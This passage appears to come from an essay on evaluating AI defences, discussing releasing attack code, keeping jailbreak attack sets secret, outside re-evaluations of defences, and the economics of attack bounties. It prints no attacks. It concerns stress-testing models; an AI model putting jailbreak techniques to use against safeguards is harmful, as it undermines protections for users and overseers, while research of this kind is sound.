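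Releasing the attack code and adversarial examples addresses much of the complaint that adaptive tests are hard to repeat, because others can at least check the examples the attack found. Releasing the defence's code saves even more work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

Openness is harder to justify for jailbreaks, because a published attack can help criminals as well as researchers. MLCommons keeps its attack texts secret, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Secrecy also makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but it means outsiders can't check whether the attacks were fair or the answers harmful. The secrecy also doesn't last, because a company can log the prompts that testers send to its model. An evaluator could give the full set of attacks to a second laboratory under an agreement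 and replace part of the set in every round.

Outside teams have less reason than a defence's designers to stop testing it early. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted only one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed a defence, and they thought re-evaluation would be worthwhile even if everyone followed their checklist. Outside results can also be consistent, as the two teams that attacked "Ensemble everything everywhere" got similar figures. However, it is hard to find people to do the work, especially for obscure defences.

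Bounties that pay experts to attack a defence can be effective, as the prize competition in Nasr's study showed. An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret, because it may have been too small to make an attack worth attempting. If an expert needs $5,000 worth of time to attempt an attack and expects a 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth making for the money only if the prize is above $100,000.
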